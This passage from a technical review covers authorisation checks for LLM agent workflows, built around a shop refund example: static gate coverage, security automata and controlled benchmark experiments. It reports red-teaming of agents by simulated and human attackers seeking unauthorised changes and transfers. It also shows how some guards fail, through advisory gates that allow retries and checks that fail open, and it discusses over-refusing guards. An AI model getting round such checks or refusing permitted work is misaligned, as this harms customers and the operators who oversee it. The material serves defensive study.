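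Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents*, define both formally. Each decision has a version v, a set of authorised actions A_v, a set of denied effects D_v, and conditions C_v under which the permission holds. For a run τ, the pending work is

P(τ) = A_latest(τ) \ done(τ),

which means the actions authorised by the latest decision minus those already completed. The run is complete within the limit H if every authorised action that is still feasible, and whose conditions still hold, is in done(τ) by H.

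Suppose the customer with the broken coffee machine also claims 250 euros for a grinder on order 7740. The reviewer approves the 420 euros for order 7731 and rejects the 250 euros. The limit is 24 hours.

| Refunds paid within 24 hours | Refusal safety | Authorisation completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Holds | Fails |
| Order 7731 only | Holds | Holds |
| Order 7740 only | Fails | Fails |
| Both | Fails | Holds |

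Paying for the grinder would break refusal safety even if the payment were reversed an hour later. But if a colleague has already refunded the coffee machine by hand, the workflow does not fail by skipping that refund, because the refund is no longer feasible.

Measuring only one of these guarantees can be misleading. Deng and colleagues took 100 cases, each with an approved and a rejected version, and ran two deliberately crude baselines on them. The baseline that never acted prevented all 100 denied effects but completed none of the 100 approvals. The one that always acted completed every approval but prevented none of the denied effects.

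Completeness also requires more than a well-behaved monitor. Basin et al. and Ligatti et al. both require a monitor to be sound, meaning it prevents violations, and transparent, meaning it leaves compliant runs alone. A policy engine that denies every refund during an outage is sound but not transparent. Even a perfectly transparent monitor does not issue the refunds it allows.

### Separation of duty

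Separation of duty is the rule that the person who proposes an action may not also approve it. Saltzer and Schroeder explain the general principle, which they call "separation of privilege". If a lock needs two keys held by different people, no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to open it. Their examples are a bank's safe-deposit box and a nuclear weapon that fires only when two people give the correct command.

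Separate nodes do not by themselves give a workflow two independent checks. If propose and authorise both call the same language model and both read the customer's message, one misleading message may cause both to err. The shop also needs to know who is behind a run. An employee who buys a coffee machine from the shop could claim a refund as a customer and then approve it as a reviewer. The authorise node can prevent this only if the state links the customer account to the staff account.

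These rules can also make a workflow impossible to finish, even when every check is correct. Suppose a refund has three steps, each of which a different person must carry out. Ana or Ben may inspect the returned machine, Ana or Chloe may approve the refund, and only Ben may release the payment.

There are four ways to fill the three steps from these lists, and only one obeys the rule: Ana inspects, Chloe approves and Ben releases the payment. If Ben is free first and inspects the machine, nobody is left to release the payment. A check applied to one step at a time would allow this, because Ben has permission to inspect. If Chloe is on holiday, the workflow cannot finish, because two people cannot fill three steps under the rule.

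In both cases the shop never pays a refund it should have refused, so refusal safety holds while completeness fails. Researchers on workflow authorisation call the question of whether a valid assignment exists "workflow satisfiability". The shop could answer it by listing the remaining assignments before it gives anyone a step. To cover Chloe's holiday, the shop needs a second approver. Letting Ana both inspect and approve would also finish the refund, but it would give up the separation between those two steps.

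### Where the checks have to fire

Many policies govern the whole procedure as well as the final action. Suppose the shop requires its agent to wait for a verdict before telling a customer the outcome. If the agent writes "your refund is on its way" before the verdict, authorise can still deny the payment, but the customer will already have read the promise.

In *PolicyGuide*, Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026) prove a theorem about where checks must run to prevent this. They treat a run as a sequence of events and call a partial run valid if some continuation would complete the procedure correctly. P_G is the set of valid partial runs for a workflow G. A first deviation is a pair (τ, e), where τ is a valid partial run that can occur, e is an action the agent can take next, and τ followed by e is no longer valid. D_G is the set of first deviations.

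A schedule S determines when the verifier, the component that checks the agent, runs. The schedule covers a first deviation if the verifier runs after τ and before e takes effect. With C_S(G) for the deviations that S covers, the theorem is that S keeps every run valid if and only if

C_S(G) = D_G.

The proof is short. If the schedule covers every first deviation, the verifier rejects each invalid step before it takes effect, so a valid run stays valid at every step. If the schedule misses one, the agent can reach that point and take the invalid step unchecked. No later step can repair the run, because any extension of an invalid partial run is also invalid.

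The result is close to complete mediation, but it covers steps in a procedure instead of file accesses. It can help decide whether a check on tool calls is enough. According to Kang and colleagues, it is enough only when every first deviation is itself a call that triggers the check. The early promise to the customer is a message, so a check on payments misses it.

How often this matters depends on the policy. Kang and colleagues classified by hand the requirements in three customer-service policies from a public benchmark. One action has to follow the outcome of another in 27 of 50 requirements for telecoms, 2 of 43 for an airline and 1 of 28 for retail. In telecoms, customers often make the repair on their own phones, so the agent may make no calls that change data, and a check on such calls then never runs.

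A check just before the action can cover almost every retail rule, which is encouraging for the shop. But none of the 28 retail rules could be verified from the call's arguments alone. The check also needed the conversation or the order record, so an authorise node that receives only the proposed refund would not be enough to enforce such a policy.

The theorem assumes an ideal verifier, which permits an event exactly when the run stays valid. A valid run must still be possible to finish, so the verifier must check whether each event leaves a way to complete the run. It would therefore have blocked the workflow from assigning the inspection to Ben. It would not have made anybody complete the refund, because a run that stops halfway can remain valid forever.

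The theorem also assumes that a rejected event cannot take effect, and that customers' replies and tool results never break the procedure themselves. The system that Kang and colleagues tested does not fully meet these conditions. Its verifier is a language model, which can misjudge a step. The verifier runs after each customer message, so the agent may take several actions before the next check. The system blocks the first unauthorised call that would change data, but then stops blocking until the customer writes again, and it lets the run continue if the verifier fails.

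They therefore present their experiments as evidence of lower risk and claim no guarantee. For stricter control, they suggest blocking every unauthorised call, denying by default when the verifier fails, and using ordinary code for any rule that can be written formally. The refund graph already does much of this for payments.

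## Checking the graph before it runs

The refund graph has nine edges, so a reviewer can confirm by eye that every path to a payment passes through authorise. Larger workflows change often, and someone would have to repeat the inspection after each change. A program can do the inspection instead, before the shop deploys the new version and without calling a model or making a payment. Examining a program without running it is called static analysis.

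### Gate coverage

In graph theory, a node d dominates a node n if every path from the start to n passes through d. Gate coverage applies this idea to permission by requiring every path to the payment to pass through at least one authorisation node. If a workflow has several authorisation nodes, no single one has to dominate the payment.

Let s be the start, A the set of authorisation nodes and P the set of protected actions. G − A is the graph after deleting the nodes in A and every edge that touches them. The workflow has gate coverage if and only if

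P ∩ Reach(G − A, s) = ∅,

where Reach(G − A, s) is the set of nodes that a search from s can find. If the search still finds a payment, the path it followed avoids every authorisation node. If it finds none, every path to a payment in the full graph must use a deleted node. The search visits each node and edge at most once, so it is fast, and when the test fails, the path shows the developer where the gap is.

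In the refund graph, deleting the authorise node also removes five of the nine edges, leaving start to propose, execute to record, refuse to record, and record to end. A search from the start reaches propose and stops there, so the graph passes the test. If a developer later adds an edge from propose to execute for premium customers, the search will find start → propose → execute and the graph will fail.

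Like a security automaton, the test covers only the actions the developer has listed as protected. It also doesn't check whether the workflow follows the verdict, so a graph in which authorise always leads to execute would pass.

### A loop that reuses an old verdict

Suppose the developer adds a repair node so that the workflow can recover from failed payments. A model in this node reads the payment system's error message, edits the refund and sends it back to the execute node. Execute now leads to record if the payment succeeds and to repair if it fails. The developer also adds the attempt number to the payment key so that the payment system does not treat the second attempt as a repeat of the first.

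The coverage test gives the same result as before. With authorise deleted, the search still stops at propose and reaches neither execute nor repair.

In the case of the customer with the broken coffee machine, the reviewer has approved 420 euros for order 7731, authorise has returned "allow", and execute sends the payment. The payment system rejects it because this order can only be refunded in full, and the total was 510 euros with a warranty. The repair node changes the amount to 510 and returns to execute, which sends the payment again. Nobody has approved 510 euros, and authorise never checked that amount. Only the separate check inside the refund function would still stop the payment.

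Authorise still dominates execute, but this guarantees only that authorise has run at some point before any payment. The shop needs a stricter rule, which is that authorise must run before each payment and after the latest edit to the refund. A small security automaton can express this. It starts with no fresh verdict and changes state at each node:

| Current state | After authorise | After propose or repair | After execute | After any other node |
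|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fresh verdict | Fresh verdict | No fresh verdict | Violation | No fresh verdict |
| Fresh verdict | Fresh verdict | No fresh verdict | No fresh verdict | Fresh verdict |
| Violation | Violation | Violation | Violation | Violation |

To check the whole graph, a program combines it with the automaton. It pairs each node with the automaton's state after that node, then searches from pair to pair. Each step follows an edge of the graph and updates the automaton. With nine nodes, counting the start and the end, and three states, there are at most 27 pairs, of which the search can reach 12. One of its paths ends in a violation:

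| Node | What happens | State of the automaton |
|---|---|---|
| Start | The request arrives | No fresh verdict |
| Propose | The model proposes 420 euros | No fresh verdict |
| Authorise | The verdict is "allow" | Fresh verdict |
| Execute | The payment fails | No fresh verdict |
| Repair | The model changes the amount to 510 euros | No fresh verdict |
| Execute | The payment goes out | Violation |

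The search itself does not use the amounts, and it leaves out the overnight wait because it looks for the shortest path.

The developer can fix the graph by routing repair back to authorise instead of execute. Authorise will then compare 510 euros with an approval for 420 and return "deny". If the shop wants the reviewer to consider the new amount, repair also has to clear the old approval. The graph then needs a limit on the number of repairs, because the rule that authorise requests approval only once will no longer end the loop.

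Like the earlier refund automaton, this one blocks legitimate retries. The developer could allow them by letting the verdict stay fresh after execute, but then a workflow that pays successfully and loops back to pay again would pass the check.

### Agentproof

General-purpose model checkers can already run this kind of search, but someone first has to describe the workflow in the checker's own language. That description takes about 60 lines for an email workflow with eight nodes, according to *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026). The program of the same name, published in March 2026, builds its model automatically from workflows in LangGraph, Google ADK, or either of the multi-agent frameworks CrewAI and AutoGen.

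LangGraph already stores nodes and edges, so Agentproof reads them from the compiled graph. In ADK, it flattens a tree of agents that run in sequence, in parallel or in a loop. It derives the edges from the list of tasks in CrewAI, and from the order in which agents speak in AutoGen. It also labels each node with one of eight kinds, such as tool, language model, router or human. It then runs six structural checks:

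1. Every exit is reachable from the start.
2. Every node that a run can reach has a path to an exit.
3. Every node except an exit has an outgoing edge.
4. Every edge out of a router is conditional.
5. The graph contains a human node, if the developer requires one.
6. Every tool node declares its tools.

The human-node check is much weaker than gate coverage, because it passes even if the human node comes after the payment. Agentproof has an optional, stronger version that applies the coverage test with human nodes as the gates. It takes a list of sensitive tools, deletes the human nodes and searches from the start for any listed tool that is still reachable.

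Xavier and colleagues tested the program on 18 workflows of 5 to 12 nodes, which they had built to include known mistakes. Five had a structural defect. Two of these had dead ends, one had agents that took turns forever without reaching an exit, one had the wrong kind of edge out of a router, and one had a tool node with no tools. In one of the dead ends, an email agent drafted replies to ordinary messages but had no edge from drafting to sending, so it would never have sent them.

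Ten of the 18 workflows had no human node. The researchers concede that some may not need one, for instance because the work is low-risk. They report a precision of 0.75 for this check, with one false alarm, excluding "arguable" cases. This implies that only three of the ten were clear violations and six were arguable. The ten also come from the weaker check, so they don't measure how often a path bypasses a reviewer who is present.

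The researchers planted the defects, so finding five of them shows what Agentproof can detect, and neither figure estimates how common these faults are in practice. Xavier and colleagues say this clearly and plan a study of public code. But *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a survey by Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), repeats the results as 27% and 55% without mentioning who built the workflows, so readers could easily mistake the percentages for failure rates.

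Speed is unlikely to be a problem. The structural checks took about 105 milliseconds on an artificial graph with 5,000 nodes and 10,713 edges. That time excludes the combined search of the graph and automaton, but this search explored at most 24 pairs in any of the 18 workflows.

### Writing "approval before deployment" as a rule

Agentproof also lets developers write policies, which it turns into automata and combines with the graph. Its policy language has seven forms:

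| Form | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `G !a` | a never happens |
| `a -> F b` | After a, b must happen before a happens again |
| `a U b` | a holds at every step until b happens |
| `a -> F[<=k] b` | After a, b must happen within k steps |
| `a -> F b -> F c` | After a, b and then c must happen before a happens again |
| `(A) AND (B)` | Both rules hold |
| `(A) OR (B)` | At least one rule holds |

A developer cannot directly write a policy that requires approval before deployment. The natural wording is "no deployment until approval", but the grammar allows negation only in the first form, so "no deployment" cannot be the first half of an "until" rule. The grammar also has no operator for "earlier in the run".

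The paper's sample rule for deployment approval is `tool:deploy -> F tool:approve`, which requires approval after deployment. This is a liveness property, meaning approval must eventually follow, so Agentproof reports a violation only if a second deployment happens before approval. Under the paper's definition, a workflow that deploys once and never asks for approval passes.

A partial workaround at run time is to tag every event except deployment as "harmless" and write `harmless U tool:approve`, but this rule would permit any number of deployments after one approval. It also would not work in the static search as the paper describes it, because a node in that search produces only its tool names or its kind, not tags.

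The sample rule catches the repair loop. If the shop registers authorise as a tool, `tool:refund -> F tool:authorise` will flag a second payment with no authorisation since the first. The coverage test handles the first payment, so the two together put a check before every payment. The two together still miss a node that edits the refund between the verdict and the first payment, which the three-state automaton would catch.

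Searching every path can find problems that sample runs miss. Xavier and colleagues generated ten random runs of each workflow, and the static search found a missing email review that those runs had not exposed. But their email rule has the same form as the deployment rule, so by their definition a single unreviewed draft should not count as a violation. Either that workflow drafts repeatedly or the program is stricter than the definition.

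All 15 policies in their tests could be written in the language, including the one for deployment. They acknowledge that they wrote both the policies and the language, so they were unlikely to propose a rule that did not fit. The deployment rule also shows that a policy can fit the grammar without doing what its name implies.

Asking a language model to write the rules could make this worse. Dantas and colleagues cite a benchmark in which GPT-4o translated descriptions into a formal planning language. Although 96.1% of the translations were valid, only 24.8% had the right meaning. GPT-4o is an old model and these were not permission rules, but the gap is large enough to justify testing each policy on a workflow known to violate it, such as the repair loop.

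### False alarms and missed paths

In LangGraph, Agentproof identifies a human node by the word "human" in its name. The refund graph's reviewer answers in a node called "await approval", so Agentproof would probably label that node a language-model step and report that the workflow has no human gate. It would probably also count a node called "humanise reply", which makes emails friendlier, as a human gate.

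Xavier and colleagues plan to look for LangGraph's breakpoints instead. This could still miss the await approval node, which pauses by calling `interrupt` from inside the node. Having the developer label human nodes explicitly would be more reliable. Agentproof's page on PyPI, the public index of Python packages, shows how to do this in a handwritten graph, but such a graph can stop matching the workflow that actually runs.

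Suppose the shop renames the node "human approval" and lists the refund tool as sensitive. The stronger check deletes the node, finds start → propose → authorise → execute, and reports a missing human gate. The shop intends refunds of up to 100 euros to take this route. A 420-euro refund cannot be executed without approval, but the graph contains no amounts, and Agentproof assumes that any run might follow any conditional edge. The search therefore finds every path in the graph, including paths that no real run can take. Xavier and colleagues have not measured how many false alarms this causes.

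The shop could remove this alarm by building its policy into the graph's structure. Authorise would send small refunds to a payment node whose function rejects anything above 100 euros. Larger refunds would go to the reviewer, then to a second authorisation node, and finally to a separate payment node. If only that last node uses the sensitive tool, every path to the tool goes through the reviewer. The shop would then have two checks and two payment nodes to maintain, so it may prefer to record the alarm as an accepted exception.

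A missing edge is more dangerous than a false alarm because it can let an unsafe workflow pass. Agentproof's guarantees depend on its extracted graph containing every move the framework permits. A node that returns a `Command` with an undeclared destination could make a move that is missing from the graph. Agentproof found every node and edge in 27 small test cases, but these used simplified stand-ins for real framework code.

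Graphs are harder to extract from real projects. *AgentFlow* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes a program of the same name that extracted graphs from the source code of 5,399 GitHub projects. The program represents an approval policy as a node between an agent and the tool the policy protects, so the coverage test could run on its graphs too. In a sample of 60 projects, it recovered a median of 28 edges per project, compared with two and zero for two simpler tools. A graph with no edges passes the coverage test automatically, so a developer should first check that the extracted graph looks complete.

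AgentFlow also misses some risks. Wang and colleagues used it to find agents in which text from a prompt could reach a dangerous tool. They then inspected 100 agents that had powerful tools but that AgentFlow had not reported, and found nine missed risks. The causes included tools attached at runtime and custom orchestration code. The miss rate for approval gates may be different, but the same causes could make AgentFlow miss a path around a gate.

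Static analysis also needs a graph that exists before the run. Dantas and colleagues point out that it cannot verify plans an agent makes during the run, which they consider the usual case in realistic deployments. If a workflow changes its own graph while running, the earlier analysis no longer applies.

Xavier and colleagues also want Agentproof to catch deliberate attempts to route around an approval. To do so, it must run automatically before every deployment, and whoever edits the workflow must not be able to alter the check. They have not tested whether an attacker could design a harmful graph that passes.

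### Proving what the steps do

The checks so far treat each node as little more than a label. *GraphFlow* aims to prove that the steps also fit together in what they do. Each step declares a precondition, which must be true of the state before it runs, and a postcondition, which is true afterwards. For every edge from a step u to a step v, the proof must establish that

Ensures_u(σ) ⇒ Requires_v(σ) for every state σ,

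meaning that whatever u guarantees is enough for v to start.

In the refund workflow, execute could require the latest verdict to cover the current order and amount. This might not hold after repair changes the amount, so the proof would fail on the edge from repair to execute. Because the conditions can include amounts, they can in principle separate small refunds from large ones, which a search of the graph alone cannot do.

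Taken literally, the rule rejects the paper's own example, in which a step that squares one number leads to a step that requires the squares of two numbers. A usable version would have to carry forward the results of earlier steps.

*GraphFlow* states two theorems. The first is that a workflow's postcondition holds if its proofs succeed, its steps behave as declared, its precondition holds and the run finishes. This could support refusal safety, but not authorisation completeness, because it doesn't guarantee that the run will finish. The second is that replaying a run from its log gives the same result every time, provided the log contains every unpredictable outcome. Replay helps with investigating a wrong payment but does not prevent one.

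The proofs apply only to diagrams without cycles or parallel branches. This excludes the repair loop and the original refund graph, where "await approval" leads back to "authorise". The version with a second authorisation node has no cycles, so its shape would qualify.

However, *GraphFlow* doesn't prove that steps carried out by people, models or outside systems are correct. It treats their correctness as an assumption, though it records their results and can check them during the run. In the refund workflow, these steps are the model's proposal, the reviewer's answer and the payment. That mainly leaves the short rule in authorise to prove, which the shop can already test directly.

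The proof system is also unfinished. An earlier version of *GraphFlow* without it handled 8,728 runs at three clinics in 2025 and completed 97.08% of them, which is evidence that the diagrams are practical but doesn't test the proofs. Most of the 255 failures came from outside systems, for example when a doctor lacked permission to place an order in a particular department. The proofs would have relied on assumptions about how those systems behave.

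*Lean4Agent* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar approach with Lean 4, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. The method allows loops and branches, and it handles model steps by assuming that each one can produce a result that satisfies its postcondition. It can find steps whose instructions do not fit together, such as one that reads a field no earlier step has written. On coding and paper-reading tasks, workflows that passed the checks did about 12% better on average than those that failed.

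Assuming that authorise can give the right verdict is not enough for permission. If authorise is a language model that sometimes gives the wrong verdict, the assumption still holds, but the shop pays refunds it should have refused. The method can also check what a model step did, but only from the record of the run, when the shop may already have paid.

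## Controlled experiments with agents under workflow checks

Static analysis has to assume that models and people carry out their steps correctly. Experiments can measure how often they do, and whether an agent still completes permitted requests when checks can block its actions. Several research groups have used τ²-bench, a public benchmark of customer-service tasks for an airline, a retailer and a telecoms company. The agent receives a written policy and a set of tools, some of which change a database. A second language model plays the customer. Some tasks require the agent to make a change, and others require it to refuse one. The benchmark compares the database's final state with the correct final state.

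The same agent can pass a task on one run and fail it on the next. Researchers therefore often report Pass^k, which estimates the chance that k runs of a task all succeed. For a task with c successes in n runs,

Pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. The benchmark score is the average over tasks. With four runs and k = 4, a task scores 1 if all four runs succeed and 0 otherwise. This is a strict measure, but a shop needs its refund workflow to work every time.

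### Guiding an agent through its policy

Kang and colleagues tested their system, PolicyGuide, with agents built on GPT 5.4, a model from March 2026. Before the tests, GPT 5.4 also turned each written policy into a graph. The telecoms graph has 127 nodes, including five authorisation nodes that each guard one tool for changing records. A program searched the graphs for record-changing tools that lacked an authorisation node and found one, a telecoms tool for switching off roaming. The researchers compared the graphs with the policies by hand and confirmed that the telecoms policy does not authorise the agent to use that tool.

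After each customer message, the verifier, which is a separate GPT 5.4 call, works through these steps before the agent replies:

1. It lists the customer's open requests and finds the saved position of each one in the graph.
2. It moves forward from that position, testing each node's condition against the conversation. A customer's word is enough for a choice or for consent, but only a tool result can establish eligibility.
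3. It stops at the first unmet condition and tells the agent what to do next.

Ordinary code then saves the new positions and the list of tools the agent may use. In one example, a customer asks for a flight and the agent tries to book it immediately. The verifier sends the agent back to ask for the customer's ID. The authorisation node allows the booking only after the agent has collected the trip details, searched for flights and obtained the customer's confirmation.

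Kang and colleagues compared PolicyGuide with an unguarded agent and with PolicyGuard, an earlier guard that uses a model to check an action only when the agent proposes a change to the database. The scores are Pass^4:

| Policy | Tasks | No guard | Action guard | PolicyGuide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 50 | 0.460 | 0.580 | 0.620 |
| Retail | 114 | 0.596 | 0.605 | 0.614 |
| Telecoms | 114 | 0.193 | 0.202 | 0.614 |
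| Mean | | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.62 |

Most of the improvement in the mean comes from telecoms, where the policy contains long procedures with a fixed order. The retail gain over no guard is 0.018, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.070 to 0.105, so it may be zero. PolicyGuide's lead over the action guard on airline tasks is also too small to distinguish from chance.

The airline average doesn't show the trade-off between the action guard and PolicyGuide. On the 24 tasks where the agent should refuse a change, the action guard scored 1.000 and PolicyGuide 0.917, a difference of two tasks. On the 26 tasks where the agent should make a change, the action guard scored 0.192, the same as no guard, while PolicyGuide scored 0.346. Even with PolicyGuide, the agent completed only 9 of these 26 tasks on all four runs. An airline that cares only about preventing forbidden changes might therefore prefer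 the action guard.

### Separating the graph from the tracker

PolicyGuide combines a graph with an external verifier, so Kang and colleagues also tested each without the other. One version put the graph in the agent's own prompt and removed the verifier. Another kept the verifier but gave it the original policy text instead of the graph. These tests used 40 telecoms tasks, of which a larger share required a refusal, so the scores differ from those in the main comparison:

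| Version | All tasks | 21 refusals | 19 permitted changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.250 | 0.429 | 0.053 |
| Graph in the agent's prompt | 0.325 | 0.571 | 0.053 |
| Verifier with policy text | 0.350 | 0.619 | 0.053 |
| Verifier with graph | 0.675 | 0.667 | 0.684 |

The graph and the verifier each helped with refusals, but they helped with permitted changes only when used together. The agent reliably completed 13 of 19 permitted-change tasks with both, compared with one task with either alone or with neither.

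In the second version, the agent had the whole procedure in its prompt, so its problem was probably keeping track of its progress, as *StateFlow* argued two years earlier. Putting the graph in the prompt reduced the score on 40 retail tasks from 0.575 to 0.350. A graph that the agent only reads is still an instruction, which the agent may fail to follow.

The experiment cannot fully separate the effect of the graph from the effect of saving a position in it. The verifier with policy text recorded the customer's requests, but without a graph it had no position to save. Part of the difference between 0.350 and 0.675 may therefore come from having a fixed place to resume, which a simpler numbered checklist might also provide.

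### Correct outcomes and correct procedures

The benchmark scores only the outcome, so an agent can pass after skipping a required step. To measure this, two of the researchers independently wrote the required order of steps for each telecoms task, then agreed on a final version. They applied it to 160 runs of each system:

| System | Correct outcome | Correct outcome and procedure |
|---|---|---|
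| No guard | 79 | 28 |
| Action guard | 88 | 21 |
| PolicyGuide | 142 | 90 |

PolicyGuide did much better on both measures, but the agent still broke the procedure in 52 of its 142 successful runs. The action guard slightly increased the number of correct outcomes without making the agent follow the procedure more often. It ran only when the agent proposed a change, which was often too late to correct an earlier step.

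PolicyGuide's gate is also advisory, since it blocks only the first unauthorised change after each customer message. Kang and colleagues tested this by forcing an agent to ignore the verifier's advice in 13 saved conversations. The gate blocked all 13 first attempts, then allowed all 182 retries of the same call before the customer's next message. The gate therefore cannot guarantee that it will stop an unauthorised change, although the forced retries don't show how often a real agent would ignore the advice. In the refund graph, by contrast, "deny" leads to the refuse node, and the agent gets no second attempt.

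The researchers also tested airline agents against simulated customers who made false claims about what they were entitled to. The customers obtained a forbidden change in 20.0% of trials with no guard, 12.5% with the action guard and 8.7% with PolicyGuide. Each setup was tested on 20 tasks, four times each, so the two guards differ by only about three trials, which is too few to say which is safer.

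### Rules written in code and checks made by a model

A check can be much simpler than PolicyGuide. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) tested four rules, written in ordinary code, on the airline tasks. Each rule reads the proposed change and the current database, then permits the change or rejects it with a reason, which the agent can use to try something else.

With GPT-4o mini, an old and inexpensive model, the four rules raised the share of successful runs from 29.6% to 42.0%. In a second experiment with new random seeds and three times as many runs, the share rose from 30.8% to 43.1%. GPT-5.2 improved from 61.2% to 71.6%, but Reddy and colleagues did not repeat that experiment, and they treat its result as suggestive.

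One rule, which checks whether a booking is eligible for cancellation, produced nearly all the improvement. It rejected 161 calls, all correctly. Another rule was right in only 5% of its rejections. A good overall score can hide a rule that mostly blocks valid requests, so teams should check each rule's rejections separately.

Blocking a bad action did not ensure that the agent recovered. On tasks where at least one rule rejected a call, the success rate rose from 13.8% to 33.1%, so about two-thirds of runs still failed. The rules prevented specific forbidden changes, but the agent often didn't find the correct alternative.

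The rules added little on the retail tasks because the retail tools already reject forbidden changes. This supports putting the refund limits inside the refund function as well as in the graph. The experimental rules also "fail open": if a rule crashes, the program allows the call. This prevents a software fault from blocking valid requests, but it is the wrong default for a payment.

*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) reports less success with checks made by a model. Im ran 2,160 conversations on airline and retail tasks, using GPT-4.1 and its smaller version as agents. In one setting, a verifier recorded objections but let the change proceed. In another, the agent had up to two chances to correct its proposal, and the change then went ahead even if the proposal still failed. In the strictest, a proposal that still failed was blocked and the conversation ended with a transfer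 to a person.

Without any checks, the agent made a change where the task allowed none in 11.1% of conversations. None of the settings reduced this significantly. One setting only recorded objections, so its result is unsurprising, but the strictest setting could have stopped the changes. In the conversations Im traced, the verifier received a summary that left out facts such as the order's status and whether the customer had logged in, so it rejected valid requests. An authorise node needs the original order record because a summary written for another purpose may omit a fact the decision depends on.

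Im also found that a model can be a poor judge of whether a check works. Human annotators confirmed 11 forbidden changes in a sample of 120 conversations. A model that read shortened transcripts passed all 11, and it still passed 10 when given the full text. A simple program caught all 11 by comparing whether the task called for a change with whether one had happened. This method requires specifying in advance whether each task calls for a change, which is easy in a benchmark but harder in a real service. It also can't detect a change of the right kind with the wrong amount.

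### A deterministic check against human attackers

In these experiments, models played the customers. *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) instead reports a public contest in which people tried to persuade a banking agent to make unauthorised transfers. The model handled the conversation, while a separate authorisation function allowed or blocked each transfer.

The function is

authorize(T, P, Π) → (D, L),

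where T is the tool call, P is a signed "passport" listing the agent's capabilities and limits, and Π is the policy. It returns a decision D (allow, deny or escalate to a person) and a signed log entry L. It works in this order:

1. If the passport is not active, deny.
2. If the passport does not list the requested capability, deny.
3. If there is no policy for that capability, deny.
4. If the agent's identity has not been verified to the level the policy requires, deny.
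5. If the call breaks any rule in the policy, such as a spending limit, deny.
6. If the passport requires approval, escalate.
7. Otherwise, allow.

Uchibeke requires five properties of an authorisation function. The same inputs must always produce the same decision, every valid input must produce a decision, and an invalid passport or a missing policy must lead to a denial. A tool must not run without an "allow", and every decision must produce a signed record. He calls the second property "completeness", but it guarantees only a decision, whereas authorisation completeness also requires the permitted action to finish. The function cannot by itself prevent a tool from running without an "allow", because that depends on the agent framework calling the function every time.

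The published software does not yet implement escalation. The passport's approval setting is also a single yes or no in the algorithm, so the shop would need an extra rule to request approval only for refunds between 100 and 1,000 euros.

The contest had five levels, and Uchibeke compares the easiest with the hardest. At the easiest, the policy had high limits and allowed transfers to anyone, and 588 of 788 attempts succeeded (74.6%). In 202 attempts, the model never proposed a transfer, so the agent's own judgement provided some protection. At the hardest level, none of the 879 attempts succeeded, despite a 5,000-dollar prize. Attackers got the model to propose transfers, but the function denied them all.

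This is good evidence that persuading the model did not change the function's decision, but much weaker evidence of how well such a policy would work in a bank. The passport at the hardest level listed no capabilities and set a spending limit of zero, so the function would also have denied every legitimate transfer, like the baseline that never acted in the tests by Deng and colleagues. A more useful experiment would permit some transfers and measure how many of them the agent completed.

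There are other reasons for caution. Participants mostly used persuasion instead of attacking the software, and they chose which level to attempt, so the two groups may have differed. Uchibeke also founded the company that develops the system. He acknowledges each of these points in the paper.

### Moving the order of steps from the model to code

Another approach is to let code control the whole sequence of steps and call the model only for particular judgements. *LLM-as-Code* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues against asking a model to run loops and choose branches when a programming language can do so exactly. In the paper's example, an agent must summarise eight web pages. A model running the loop may fetch one page twice, miss another or stop early, whereas three lines of code will visit each page once.

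Small error rates compound over long tasks. If a model makes each choice correctly with probability p, independently of the others, it makes n correct choices in a row with probability p^n. At 99% accuracy, the chance of 50 correct choices in a row is about 61%. This is probably too pessimistic, since real agents can notice and repair some mistakes. The argument is still strong for permission checks, because skipping one may be enough to cause harm.

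Qi and colleagues tested an agent of this kind on three groups of tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate a desktop computer. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the agent completed 86.8% of the tasks within 15 steps. The same model scored 72.1% on a public leaderboard with a limit of 100 steps, and the best rival scored 80.4%. The researchers did not test the parts of their system separately, so other differences between the agents may explain some of the gain. They also did not measure whether the agent followed any permission rules.

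In their method, the program selects which functions to call as it runs, so reviewers have no complete graph to inspect beforehand. A developer would therefore need to enforce permission inside the protected function.

In *Blueprint First, Model Second*, Qiu, Ye and colleagues (2025) fix the agent's sequence of steps in a program that an expert writes in advance. On TravelPlanner, a benchmark of trip-planning requests, their agent produced an acceptable plan for 35.56% of requests. ATLAS, a multi-agent system that used the same model, did so for 18.00%.

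The program broke common-sense rules, such as not visiting the same restaurant more than once, 11 times, compared with 275 for ATLAS. It did worse than ATLAS on the traveller's explicit requirements, such as a budget, with 336 violations against 265. Qiu and colleagues say that they concentrated on the common-sense rules and could add checks for the explicit requirements.

To test whether the program won only because it contained more information about the rules, the researchers added all its rules to the competing agents' prompts. On 100 tasks, the best competitor scored 24.5 and the program scored 37.2. This suggests that enforcing a rule in code works better than putting it in a model's prompt, which is why the shop took its refund limits out of the prompt.

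However, some of the figures are inconsistent. Eleven violations could make at most 11 of 1,000 plans fail, yet about 46% of the program's plans failed at least one common-sense rule. The score of 37.2 is supposed to be the average share of rules satisfied, but by that definition the main results would give the program about 71. The direction of the result is plausible, but its size is uncertain.

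Qiu and colleagues also describe a live system at Alibaba that diagnoses memory faults on servers. One diagnostic step briefly freezes the server, so operators must first stop sending it customer traffic. The program blocks the step until they have. Before this check was added, someone ran the step on a busy server about six times a quarter. Afterwards, there were no such incidents. The comparison has no control group, but it involves a real protected action, which makes it more relevant to the shop than a higher score on a travel benchmark.

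### What the checks cost

Checks made by a model usually take longer than rules in code. *AgentBouncer* (2026) describes a guard that uses a model to check selected system calls made by programming agents. *TraceGrant* (2026) sets up a contract for each task and adds about one model call. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) applies formal rules to the τ²-bench tasks.

| Source | Basis of the decision | Effect on time | Effect on cost |
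|---|---|---|---|
| Kang and colleagues | A model, before each reply | 5.5 to 5.8 times as long | $0.34 to $0.56 more per conversation |
| *AgentBouncer* | A model, for selected calls | 79% longer | 38% higher |
| *TraceGrant* | A contract for each task | 32% to 41% longer | 25% to 37% more tokens |
| *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* | Formal rules | Changes by less than 7% | Changes by less than 4% |
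| Uchibeke | Rules in code | Median of 53 milliseconds per decision, excluding the customer's network | No model calls |

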